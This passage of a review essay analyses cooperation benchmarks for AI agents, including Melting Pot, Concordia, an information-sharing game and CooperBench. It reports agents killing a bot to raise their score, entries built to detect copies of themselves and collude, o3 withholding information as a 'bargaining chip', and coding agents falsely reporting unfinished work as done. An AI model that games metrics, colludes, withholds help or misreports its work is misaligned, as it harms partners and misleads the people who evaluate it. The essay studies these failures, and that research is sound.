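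The winning team hand-wrote a separate program for each of the four substrates and adjusted it after watching how it performed, rather than training agents to cooperate. The programs distinguished fellow focal agents from background bots and used a standard route-finding method to reach their goals. In an analysis of eight entries, the winner was the weakest at the prisoner's dilemma. The top two teams ranked high because of their results in a few substrates and did very badly in others.

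High scores also often coincided with poor results for the bots. In a video of the territory game, two focal agents kill the only background player and then divide the land peacefully. Suppose the three players could earn 10 points each by sharing the land, but the two survivors earn 14 each. The killing then lowers the total from 30 to 28 but raises the focal score from 10 to 14. By the contest's measure this is an improvement, although two agents have cooperated against a third.

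Teams had some exposure to the held-out scenarios before the final test. During a ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their agents in response, though they couldn't see the bots' code. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public practice ones more than they had intended. They conclude that separate rankings for each substrate and more than one measure of welfare would have discouraged such entries.

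Did the other leading entries have the same weakness? Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked for an answer in the contest's data. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the sixteen tags, after they removed duplicates and any tag whose presence did not go with lower scores. They then modelled each entry's expected score as a product of seven factors:

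expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

λⱼ is the entry's estimated strength in ability j if the scenario requires that ability, and otherwise a base rate ρ, which is the same for all abilities. The expected score in a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities is therefore ρ⁷. Small differences in ρ change this score considerably, since a base rate of 0.95 gives 0.70 and one of 0.90 gives 0.48.

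The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, meaning they did well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that several leading teams, including some whose agents had learned by trial and error, gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no extra reward.

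This is suggestive, but a high base rate could also come from competence at moving around and collecting things, which helps everywhere. Some tags applied to very few scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are rough. The winner was clearly fitted to particular games, and the learned entries near the top probably were too.

### The Concordia contest

The next contest, held in late 2024, used text instead of pixels. It ran in Concordia, a simulation in which players state in ordinary English what they want to do, and a language model acting as "game master" decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 197 participants made 878 submission attempts and 25 teams entered a final agent.

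Every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was small even then. Teams wrote only the scaffolding, the code that stores memories, does calculations and builds the model's prompts. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage. It also means the results compare ways of using one old model and provide little evidence of what current models can do.

The organisers built five settings and tagged them in advance with the abilities they expected each to require.

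| Setting | Situation | Tagged abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different tastes choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
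| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking for better pay and earning a wage | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Teams had two months to practise on public versions with known partners. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, which kept the five basic situations but changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners. As in Melting Pot, an agent was sometimes part of the majority and sometimes a lone visitor. The organisers based the partners on familiar human types, including naive altruists, stubborn players and people who cooperate only if others do. Most partners gave an agent a chance to cooperate, but the organisers included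 some that did not, to test whether the agent would notice.

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and the gap d between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player should win. On the usual scale:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The leader, MegaMind, had 1588 points, 111 more than the organisers' baseline "rational agent". A gap that large predicts that the higher-rated side will win about 65% of the time. MegaMind led fifth place by only 26 points, which predicts 54%.

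The five leading entries and the baseline then played one another. The next table compares the two stages. The third column shows each agent's range of places in the first stage under five ranking methods: Elo, three voting rules that treat results as ballots, and an experimental method that skips averaging.

| Agent | First-stage Elo | First-stage places, five methods | Final Elo | Final place by Elo |
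|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1–2 | 1433 | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1–5 | 1538 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1–6 | 1476 | 4 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 2–13 | 1561 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 5–6 | 1533 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 14–17 | 1459 | 5 |

The agents that did best with the organisers' characters in the first stage did not do best with each other in the final. MegaMind led the first stage by nearly every method, but in the final it came last by Elo, below the baseline, and fourth of six by the three voting rules. Cgcal won the final by every method, though one method had placed it thirteenth in the first stage.

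The agents' designs may explain this. MegaMind uses the history of an interaction to pick one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. Cgcal tries to find common ground with the others while still considering its own profit. Countering may work well against simple characters but badly against other elaborate agents, though nobody tested this, and six finalists are a small sample.

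### Where the language agents failed

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and the average in one was close to 0.9. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline.

The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these tags a setting carried: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. A language model that read the logs found agents that drifted away from their task, made selfish choices or lost track of their goals. Teams complained that an agent's actions often didn't match what it had just said, which matters a great deal to a partner who relies on its promises.

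Several teams also reported that their agents did much better in the practice phase. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting may explain part of the poor results. If so, such agents could do better than they did here.

### Cooperativeness, persuasion or skill?

The organisers wanted to measure how well an agent finds and achieves mutual gains. Their formal protocol would score an agent by the share of players who end up cooperating. But in the contest, a language model scored each agent's individual outcome. The organisers justify this by saying they designed the settings so that an agent should prosper only if it cooperates.

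That holds for reaching a deal, but not for dividing the gains, as with the folding bicycle in Anthropic's market. An agent that bargains harder could score higher without creating any additional benefit. Elo ratings also favour such agents because they reward coming out ahead. One team described its agent as a manipulator built for a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had told entrants to look for mutual gains.

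Smith and colleagues used the same kind of model as Tešić and colleagues and found that persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline. But persuasion can benefit the whole group, as when a worker talks colleagues into a successful strike, or mainly the persuader, as when a friend always talks the group into going to his favourite pub.

The finding is also less specific than it sounds. The table of settings shows that every setting except Haggling is tagged for persuasion, so a high "persuasion" ability is hard to distinguish from doing well at everything but haggling. Only Reality Show is tagged for following conventions, and only Pub Coordination is tagged for coordination, so the penalties for those two tags may just mean that these settings were difficult.

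General programming skill probably mattered too. In a survey after the contest, entrants who rated their own programming ability higher tended to finish in better positions (a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, where first place is 1). Higher self-rated knowledge of game theory was weakly associated with a worse finish (0.20). At most twenty teams answered, and self-ratings are unreliable, but the pattern fits the idea that careful engineering mattered more than insight into cooperation.

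Contestants will look for private conventions like the lamp code even in a test meant to rule them out. An entry called Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself so it could cooperate with them, and another, Sherlock, changed its strategy depending on whether potential colluders were present. They finished twentieth and twenty-third of 26 by Elo, so these tricks did not work well.

A high score in this contest is therefore best read as skill at getting good outcomes in conversation, which includes some skill at cooperating. To distinguish cooperation from persuasion, an evaluator could record the partners' payoffs and give each agent, in the same scenario, a chance to persuade a partner into a deal that helps both and a chance to persuade it into a deal that helps only the agent. An agent that takes the first chance and passes up the second is cooperative as well as persuasive.

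### Who chooses the strangers

A held-out partner is new to the agent, but the benchmark's designers chose it. Leibo and colleagues accepted a bot into Melting Pot after watching it for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and confirming that it behaved as they had trained it to. This shows that the bot works as intended, but not that similar partners exist outside the suite or that the suite includes the partners most likely to cause trouble.

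Trivedi and colleagues define an agent's cooperative intelligence as its average score over a distribution of scenarios, so the definition's usefulness depends on the choice of distribution. More scenarios do not help much if they come from the same few ideas about how players behave. Because the ranking of agents can change with the mix of partners, reporting a score for each type of partner, including the type with which an agent scores lowest, would at least let readers apply different weights.

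Cross-play among contestants brings in partners that the organisers did not write, and in the Concordia final this was enough to displace the leader. But the partners in that final all ran on the same model, and their makers had read the same rules and practised on the same public scenarios. An agent in a real market would also meet people, older software and systems built for different purposes.

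The designer therefore has to argue that the chosen partners represent those the agent is likely to meet. A car company can record how drivers behave on real roads and compare its bots with the recordings. Developers of agents that will deal mainly with other companies' agents have much less to compare with, because many of those agents do not exist yet and the existing ones may change with the next model release.

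## Capability and cooperation in teams with one goal

In the contests with strangers, an agent's interests often conflicted with its partners'. Some researchers remove this conflict by giving the whole team one goal, so that no agent gains by defecting. If general ability were enough to make a model a good partner, capable models should cooperate well in these teams.

### From one system's score to a group's result

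The argument against relying on capability scores is that most benchmarks test one system on its own, while a group's result also depends on what its members are willing to do and who their partners are. Two models with equal scores can therefore produce different results in a group.

Tewolde and colleagues found only two multi-agent entries on popular leaderboards in April 2026: Vending-Bench, which is a business simulation, and a group of knowledge benchmarks on finance. Even that count seems too high, since knowing about finance is different from dealing with other agents. Leaderboards don't include everything developers test, but they contain the scores that buyers and journalists can easily compare.

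The repeated games support the claim about willingness and partners, since Affonso's 25 models differed little on coordination but enormously on cooperation. But the conclusion is only that models with equal capability scores *can* get different results, which a single example would establish. It would take an experiment with several models to find out how often this happens, or whether capability scores help predict how a model will behave in a team.

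### Ten agents with information to share

Yadav and colleagues tested teams of ten copies of the same model in a game with 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent starts with different pieces. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces it holds, and submit any task for which it has all four. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can send unlimited messages without penalty, and they keep a copy of any piece they send.

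An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximise the team's total revenue. Sending a piece can raise the recipient's revenue and doesn't change the sender's, so the game is not a social dilemma. A selfish agent would be indifferent about sending the piece, while an agent that followed its instructions would always send it. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap.

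The best policy is to ask every holder for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit immediately. Each task then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in ten two-round cycles. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because some later tasks need fewer requests as information spreads.

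The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of the optimum by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finishing 161 tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini finished 103, half of the optimum, while o3 finished only 34, or 17%. These figures are averages over five runs per model, and the gap between o3 and o3-mini is far larger than the uncertainty in either. The comparison is a strong example for the argument because o3 has the higher capability scores but did worse.

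Yadav and colleagues go further and conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They compared the teams' output with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.16. With eight models, that figure is very imprecise. The usual way to find its margin of error is to transform the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.161

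which has a standard error of 1/√(8 − 3), or 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforming back gives a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.78. The data are compatible with a strong positive relation, a fairly strong negative one, or none. They show that the researchers did not find a clear relation, which is weaker than finding that there isn't one.

The number of finished tasks also mixes willingness with skill, so even a precise correlation would not have answered the question about cooperation alone.

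### Unwilling or overloaded?

To separate cooperation from competence, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program asks all the listed holders for every missing piece, and the agents decide only whether to reply and when to submit. The researchers count any shortfall in this version as a failure to cooperate. In the other version, the program answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. They count a shortfall in that version as a lack of competence. The table gives output as a percentage of the optimum.

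| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The method works well for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash does nearly as well as Sonnet 4 when the program asks for it, but very badly when it has to ask for itself, so its problem is asking for information rather than sharing it. The three OpenAI reasoning models, by contrast, come close to the optimum when the program replies for them but stay below 20% when they have to reply themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models can play the game but choose not to send information, or fail to send it.

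The figures for o3-mini don't fit that conclusion. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6% of requests, so it doesn't seem to have been withholding information. When the program made the requests instead, o3-mini had less to do and its teammates' requests were for exactly what they needed, yet output fell by two thirds. If o3-mini had remained as willing to share, better requests should have helped.

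The detailed results in the appendix show what changed.

| Model | Requests answered: nothing automated / requests automated | Ready tasks submitted: nothing automated / requests automated |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% / 76.5% | 95.4% / 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% / 65.0% | 95.1% / 70.5% |
| o3 | 60.1% / 61.7% | 44.6% / 42.6% |

With automated requests, o3-mini still answered three quarters of them but left about 40% of its ready tasks unsubmitted. An agent that holds all four pieces needs no help to submit, and Yadav and colleagues treat the share of ready tasks submitted as a sign of competence. More oddly, GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before but submitted a smaller share of its ready tasks, and its output halved.

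Unsubmitted tasks explain only part of the collapse. O3-mini finished about 35 tasks in this version, so about 58 must have been ready, and submitting all of them would have brought it to only 28% of the optimum. Most tasks never became ready. Missing replies can sharply reduce the number of ready tasks, because every task needs four pieces. If each piece arrived with a probability of 0.765, all four would arrive only 34% of the time, compared with 80% at a probability of 0.946. But agents can ask again, and GPT-5-mini did better when it answered 45% of requests than when it answered 65%, so the share of requests answered can't fully explain the collapse either.

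Yadav and colleagues don't explain the drop, but one possibility is overload. Every round, the program asks every holder of every missing piece, so each agent faces a long list of requests and may lose track of its own work. An overloaded agent could look exactly like an unwilling one. The version with automated replies has the opposite weakness, because it shows only what agents can do when they don't have to answer requests.

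The decomposition therefore doesn't fully separate capability from cooperation, at least for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. The evidence that o3 cooperates poorly is stronger because it doesn't come from this experiment alone. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes that agents wrote to themselves each round for mentions of withholding information or using it as leverage. They found them in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market and bargaining can't help the team.

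For o3-mini the figure was 0.1%. The notes seem to come from a different set of runs, in which o3-mini finished only 27 tasks on average, so its team did badly even though the model wrote almost nothing about withholding. That fits confusion or overload better than a strategy.

### A rule, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies, all without automation. In the first, they gave agents the best policy in three lines: request what you need, send what others request, submit at once. In the second, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. In the third, they hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes, in case a visible scoreboard had encouraged rivalry.

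| Tasks finished | No remedy | Explicit policy | Sharing bonus | Hidden scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

The researchers took a gain from the explicit policy as a sign that an agent lacked competence, and a gain from the bonus as a sign that it lacked willingness. By that reasoning, o3 was unwilling, since the bonus nearly tripled its output. But GPT-5-mini, which they had classed as uncooperative, gained more from the policy. The policy also tells agents to send information when asked, so it can help a reluctant agent as well as a confused one.

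The bonus pays the sender $1,000 for each piece, so even a selfish agent has an incentive to reply. Yet o3 answered only 69% of requests and GPT-5-mini only 60%. Some of the missing replies may have been unnecessary because another holder had already sent the piece. If that doesn't explain the gap, something besides indifference kept these agents from replying.

A better test would combine the two experiments by paying the bonus while the program makes the requests. If o3-mini's performance recovered, that would mean it had been able to keep up but had lacked a reason to. If it stayed near 17%, unwillingness was probably not the problem. Having the program ask only one holder for each piece, instead of every holder, would show how much the number of messages matters.

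The remedies can help someone building a team of agents whatever the cause, since three lines of instruction doubled GPT-5-mini's output. They also show that a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the model. However, no remedy reversed the order of o3 and o3-mini.

### Two programmers and one codebase

Software offers a more realistic version of the same problem, because programmers who share a goal can still break each other's work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks that test this, built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each adds one feature. The features are compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing code that implements them together, but they usually require changes to the same lines or to parts of the code that depend on each other.

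Each agent works on its own copy of the code, sees only the description of its own feature, and can send its partner messages at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of these tests. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Khatua and colleagues call this the curse of coordination. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On very easy tasks, the agents had enough attention left to coordinate, and on very hard ones, even a single agent mostly failed.

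In a revised version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, whereas pairs of agents solved about three in ten, so the constraints don't make the work impossible. This result responds to the possible objection that comparing pairs of agents with a lone agent is unfair, because a lone agent has no changes to merge and splitting the work is simply harder.

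Weak programming does not seem to explain the failures either. On tasks where each agent could add its own feature alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. Some of these failures may be due to inconsistency, since an agent that has solved a task once may fail on the next attempt. If each agent succeeded on 85% of repeat attempts, both would succeed only 72% of the time even with perfect coordination, which would still leave many of the failures unexplained.

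Agents succeeded about as often without a message tool as with one. When they had the tool, they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and for most models this reduced the number of conflicting edits. But the agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without ever discussing what the code should do. In one case, they divided the file correctly but failed because they had not agreed on the values their two parts needed to share.

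Early, specific plans helped agents avoid conflicts. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first message had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs, and the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. However, the agents chose whether to plan, so part of the difference may be because pairs that planned were already more likely to do well.

To find the causes of failure, the researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each to one of three groups:

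- In 42%, an agent knew what its partner was doing and worked as if it didn't. One agent heard exactly where its partner would insert some code, then wrote its own part as though that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One announced a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the merged code contained no such check.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example when an agent asked its partner to choose between two approaches and got no answer.

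An agent that breaks a promise here gains nothing, since its own feature usually fails along with its partner's, so broken promises don't seem to be defection. An agent that falsely reports finished work is more likely mistaken about what it has done. Khatua and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that models learn to distrust claims they can't check. This is sensible when a user is deceptive but unhelpful with a colleague whose work they can't see. The percentages come from the researchers' own reading of a fairly small sample, so they are better evidence that all three problems occur than of how common each one is.

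### Adding more agents

Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 of their tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent adds a feature that must also work. If agents succeeded or failed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two would imply about 83% for each, so three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, so the agents seem to have made each other's work harder.

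Yadav and colleagues report a similar collapse when they doubled their teams to twenty agents, but their figures for the two team sizes measure different things. O3-mini's reported efficiency falls from 95.4% to 46.8%. The first figure is its efficiency at submitting ready tasks, while the second is its output as a share of the approximate optimum. The larger team finished 187 tasks, which is 46.8% of the 400 that twenty agents could ideally finish. The figures for the other seven models match their output in the same way. Measured by output, o3-mini's ten-agent team had scored 51%, so doubling its size lowered its score by about 5 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 did get much worse, falling from 42% to 20%, while o3 hardly changed.

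More recent models also differ in how well they handle larger teams. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan for agents that act together in a physical environment. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. A small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. At least in this kind of task, more capable models seem to lose less performance as teams grow.

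### Finishing the soup and working well together

All these tests score a team on whether it finishes the task. A finished task can hide poor teamwork, which researchers have looked for using a cooking game.

In the simplified version of the video game Overcooked used in research, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Both receive the same points for every soup, so their interests agree completely. The difficulty is dividing the work, because the cooks can block each other in a narrow passage, fetch the same onion, or each wait for the other to bring a dish. The layout determines how much they need each other. In an open kitchen either can make soup alone, but if a counter divides the room, one may have all the onions and the other the only pot.

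The game is also a common test of how agents work with people. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a benchmark for language models, gives its two agents different sets of possible actions, so neither can finish an order alone. Each has to work out what it can't do, ask the other for help in words, and respond when the other asks. The benchmark scores this process as well as the finished dish.

If a team can't finish an order without cooperating, a finished order shows that the agents cooperated, but not that they would have chosen to. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) therefore adds kitchens in which either agent could do all the work alone, so a second cook is useful only if the pair saves time or effort. Suppose one agent takes 60 steps to fill an order while its partner stands idle, and another pair shares the work and takes 35. Both teams get the same completion score because both complete the order.

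The study checks the record of each game for repeated work, slow responses to requests, messages that had no effect, and results that depend on the partner. Across three families of models, teams often completed their orders but did badly on these measures. Agents duplicated actions, left requests unanswered, and relied on a checking program to correct their moves. Results also depended on which model took which role. Prompting the agents to think about what their partner knew or intended improved some of the measures but did not reliably remove the failures.

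How much this matters depends on the job. A wasted step in a simulated kitchen does almost no harm, and a company might be willing to pay for some duplicated work if it gets the result. Reliance on a checker is more worrying, because an agent in use may not have one. Dependence on partners and roles matters too, since a team that succeeds may fail when a developer replaces one of its models.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

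In a team with one goal, a more capable model has no reason to use its ability against its partners. Better memory, planning and attention to messages should help, so many of these failures may disappear as models improve. CooperBench is the best benchmark for checking this, because researchers have rerun it with later models.

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, tested GPT-5.5 on nearly the full set. It gave pairs of agents a shared version-control system so they could fetch each other's changes. It also tried a structured team, in which a lead and a member share a task list and a scratchpad, and the lead combines their work. A smaller run used a different agent program, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. In September, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. Its structured system turns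 recurring problems into binding rules, such as a required review before an agent changes code that others depend on.

| Model and test | One agent | Plain pair | Structured team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, original study | about 50% | about 25% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex program, about 650 tasks | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 with a second agent program, about 50 tasks | 56% | 42% | 58% |
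| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The curse has nearly gone for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The 5-point gap between one agent and a plain pair could even be chance with about 650 tasks, particularly as they come from only 34 groups of related features. But the same model loses 14 points in the other program, and Opus 4.6, which is newer than the models in the original study, still passes only half as many tasks in a plain pair as it does alone. The improvement can't be credited to the model alone, because the agents in the GPT-5.5 pairs could also see each other's work. Running the original GPT-5 in Codex with shared version control would help to separate the two effects.

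Even the comparison with a single agent is unsettled, because CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) gives the published result for a single agent in Codex as 48% rather than 56%. If so, the plain pair was slightly ahead. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks, more than a quarter, as broken. If neither pairs nor single agents could pass those tasks, including them lowered every score in the original study but did not change the ratio between the two.

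Most of the remaining failures in the GPT-5.5 runs came from combining the two agents' work. In 32% of the plain pairs, the agents copied from each other until both submitted the same code, which contained one agent's solution but not the other's. When a plain pair's edits conflicted, the scoring program used only the first agent's changes, which lacked the second feature. The structured team did better because its lead was responsible for producing one combined version. Its tools also helped. In a set of 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad cut successes from 31 to 15, though a few runs did not finish.

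Structure didn't clearly make a second agent worthwhile. The full team beat one agent by about 5 points on the large set and by one or two tasks on the small ones, but its median time was longer, at 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50. The plain pair was the fastest, at 3 minutes 26. A developer who wants correct code and can use a single agent has little reason so far to use two. Many teams won't have that choice, because their agents belong to different companies or have different information. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents, and Khatua and colleagues cite its finding that models that can do a task alone do worse when they have to collaborate on it.

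Results with the newest models suggest that capability only partly explains whether agents cooperate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store that they could write to and read from, without telling them to coordinate. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 of its trials, but so did the older GPT-5.4. The tiny GPT-5 Nano coordinated in 45 of 49, while a model from Google's top Pro line never did. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's cheaper range, coordinated every time and a more expensive Claude model did not, although the two belonged to different generations and ran with different effort settings.

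The differences came mainly from whether agents wrote to the store, not from whether they read it. All of these models can easily write a note. An agent that doesn't write one may not have realised that its partner would look, or it may have realised and not bothered. Telling the agent that its partner reads the store would help show which. If it then starts writing notes, it hadn't realised its partner would look. If it still doesn't, raising its score on capability benchmarks is unlikely to make it a better teammate.

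## People as partners

Two agents that do almost equally well with unfamiliar AI partners can do very differently with people. In the card game Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, an agent trained with other-play averaged 22.5 points with AI partners it had not encountered in training, and an older agent averaged 21.1. With people, they averaged 15.8 and 9.2, which widened the gap from 1.4 points to 6.6. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected these figures from earlier work and warn that test conditions varied.

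People may misunderstand what an agent is doing, adapt their play to it, take advantage of it, or stop trusting it. A copy of the agent does none of these, and a bot with fixed habits does few of them.

### Learning to cook with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain why training an agent with copies of itself works for competition but not for teamwork. In a zero-sum game, if an agent expects a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. When players share a payoff, a mistake hurts both, so an agent that aims for 8 points may get 1 if its partner makes an unexpected move.

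They tested the idea in Overcooked, a game where two cooks make soup. They recorded people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and split the recordings in half. They used one half to train a program to imitate human play, then trained an agent to work with that program. They used the other half to train a second imitator, which stood in for a person during tests. They compared their agent with two others, one trained only with copies of itself and one trained with a population of other agents.

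With the simulated person, the agent trained on human data did far better than the other agents. The researchers then paid 60 people online to play in all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained on human data scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play), but smaller than in the simulation.

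Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for it while the human filled the bottom one. In another, it would only go around the counter in one direction and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. People can raise the team's score by learning to step aside, but then only the human is adapting.

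The researchers also considered whether practice with an imitator helped simply because imitators behave more erratically than trained agents and so expose their partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but two years later Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a better partner from variety alone. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start of training, halfway to its final reward, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to do well with all 96 of these partners, which had different conventions and levels of skill. The earlier, less skilled versions mattered most. Without them, the new agent's deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

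In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of agents and stated a preference after every two games. Teams with the study's new agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to all the rival agents, including one trained with an imitation of human play.

Training with varied partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation those partners show. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method assumes people approach the task as the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method ignores this preference and adds onions, making a mixed soup that matches no order and earns nothing.

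### Good scores from unpopular partners

Siu and colleagues compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to like it better. Their 29 participants played three games of Hanabi with each agent without knowing which was which. The researchers found no significant difference in score (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* adds that players found the other-play agent unpredictable and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

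A study of 29 people could easily miss a modest difference in score. But the participants seem to have been judging something other than the score. Their ratings of the team's play correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's play were not significantly related to it.

Strouse and colleagues similarly found that teams delivered about as much soup with either of two of their weaker agents, but people preferred the one that had trained with an imitation of human play (p = 0.003). People may also object to a partner they consider able. In one condition of *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), players rated an agent called Ignorant as no less competent than two others but often complained that it was not a good teammate.

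*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a larger experiment than the 2021 Hanabi study. It had 241 participants, and players preferred some learned agents to rule-based ones. The 2021 result therefore doesn't show that people dislike learned agents in general.

Participants in an experiment have to finish the session, but people at home or at work can stop using an AI partner they dislike. Preferences matter partly for this reason, since a team's potential score is irrelevant once the person quits.

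### Taking advantage of a machine

Overcooked and Hanabi players want the same result as their partners. In a mixed-motive setting, a person may also gain by exploiting a cooperative agent.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on how people cooperate with AI. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues found that people cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Distrust can't explain this result, because people expected both partners to be equally cooperative. Psychologists call the drop in cooperation the machine penalty. It is clearest in single-round games without communication, a format that many tests of language models also use.

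People may cooperate with machines about as much as with each other if the machines can talk to them. In 2018, Crandall and colleagues gave a machine pre-written messages to send during play. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and do not directly affect the payoffs. The messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, which brought human–machine pairs to about the level of human pairs.

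Cooperation also depends on what people know about their partner. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported in 2019 that openness about an algorithm can reduce efficiency, and several experiments from 2025 found that people cooperate less when they know they face an AI. A developer could therefore raise an agent's cooperation score by letting people think it was human. Since users have good reason to want to know, the score that matters is the one an agent gets after disclosure. Testing a second group that isn't told would show how much disclosure lowers the score.

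### A conversation with GPT-5.2

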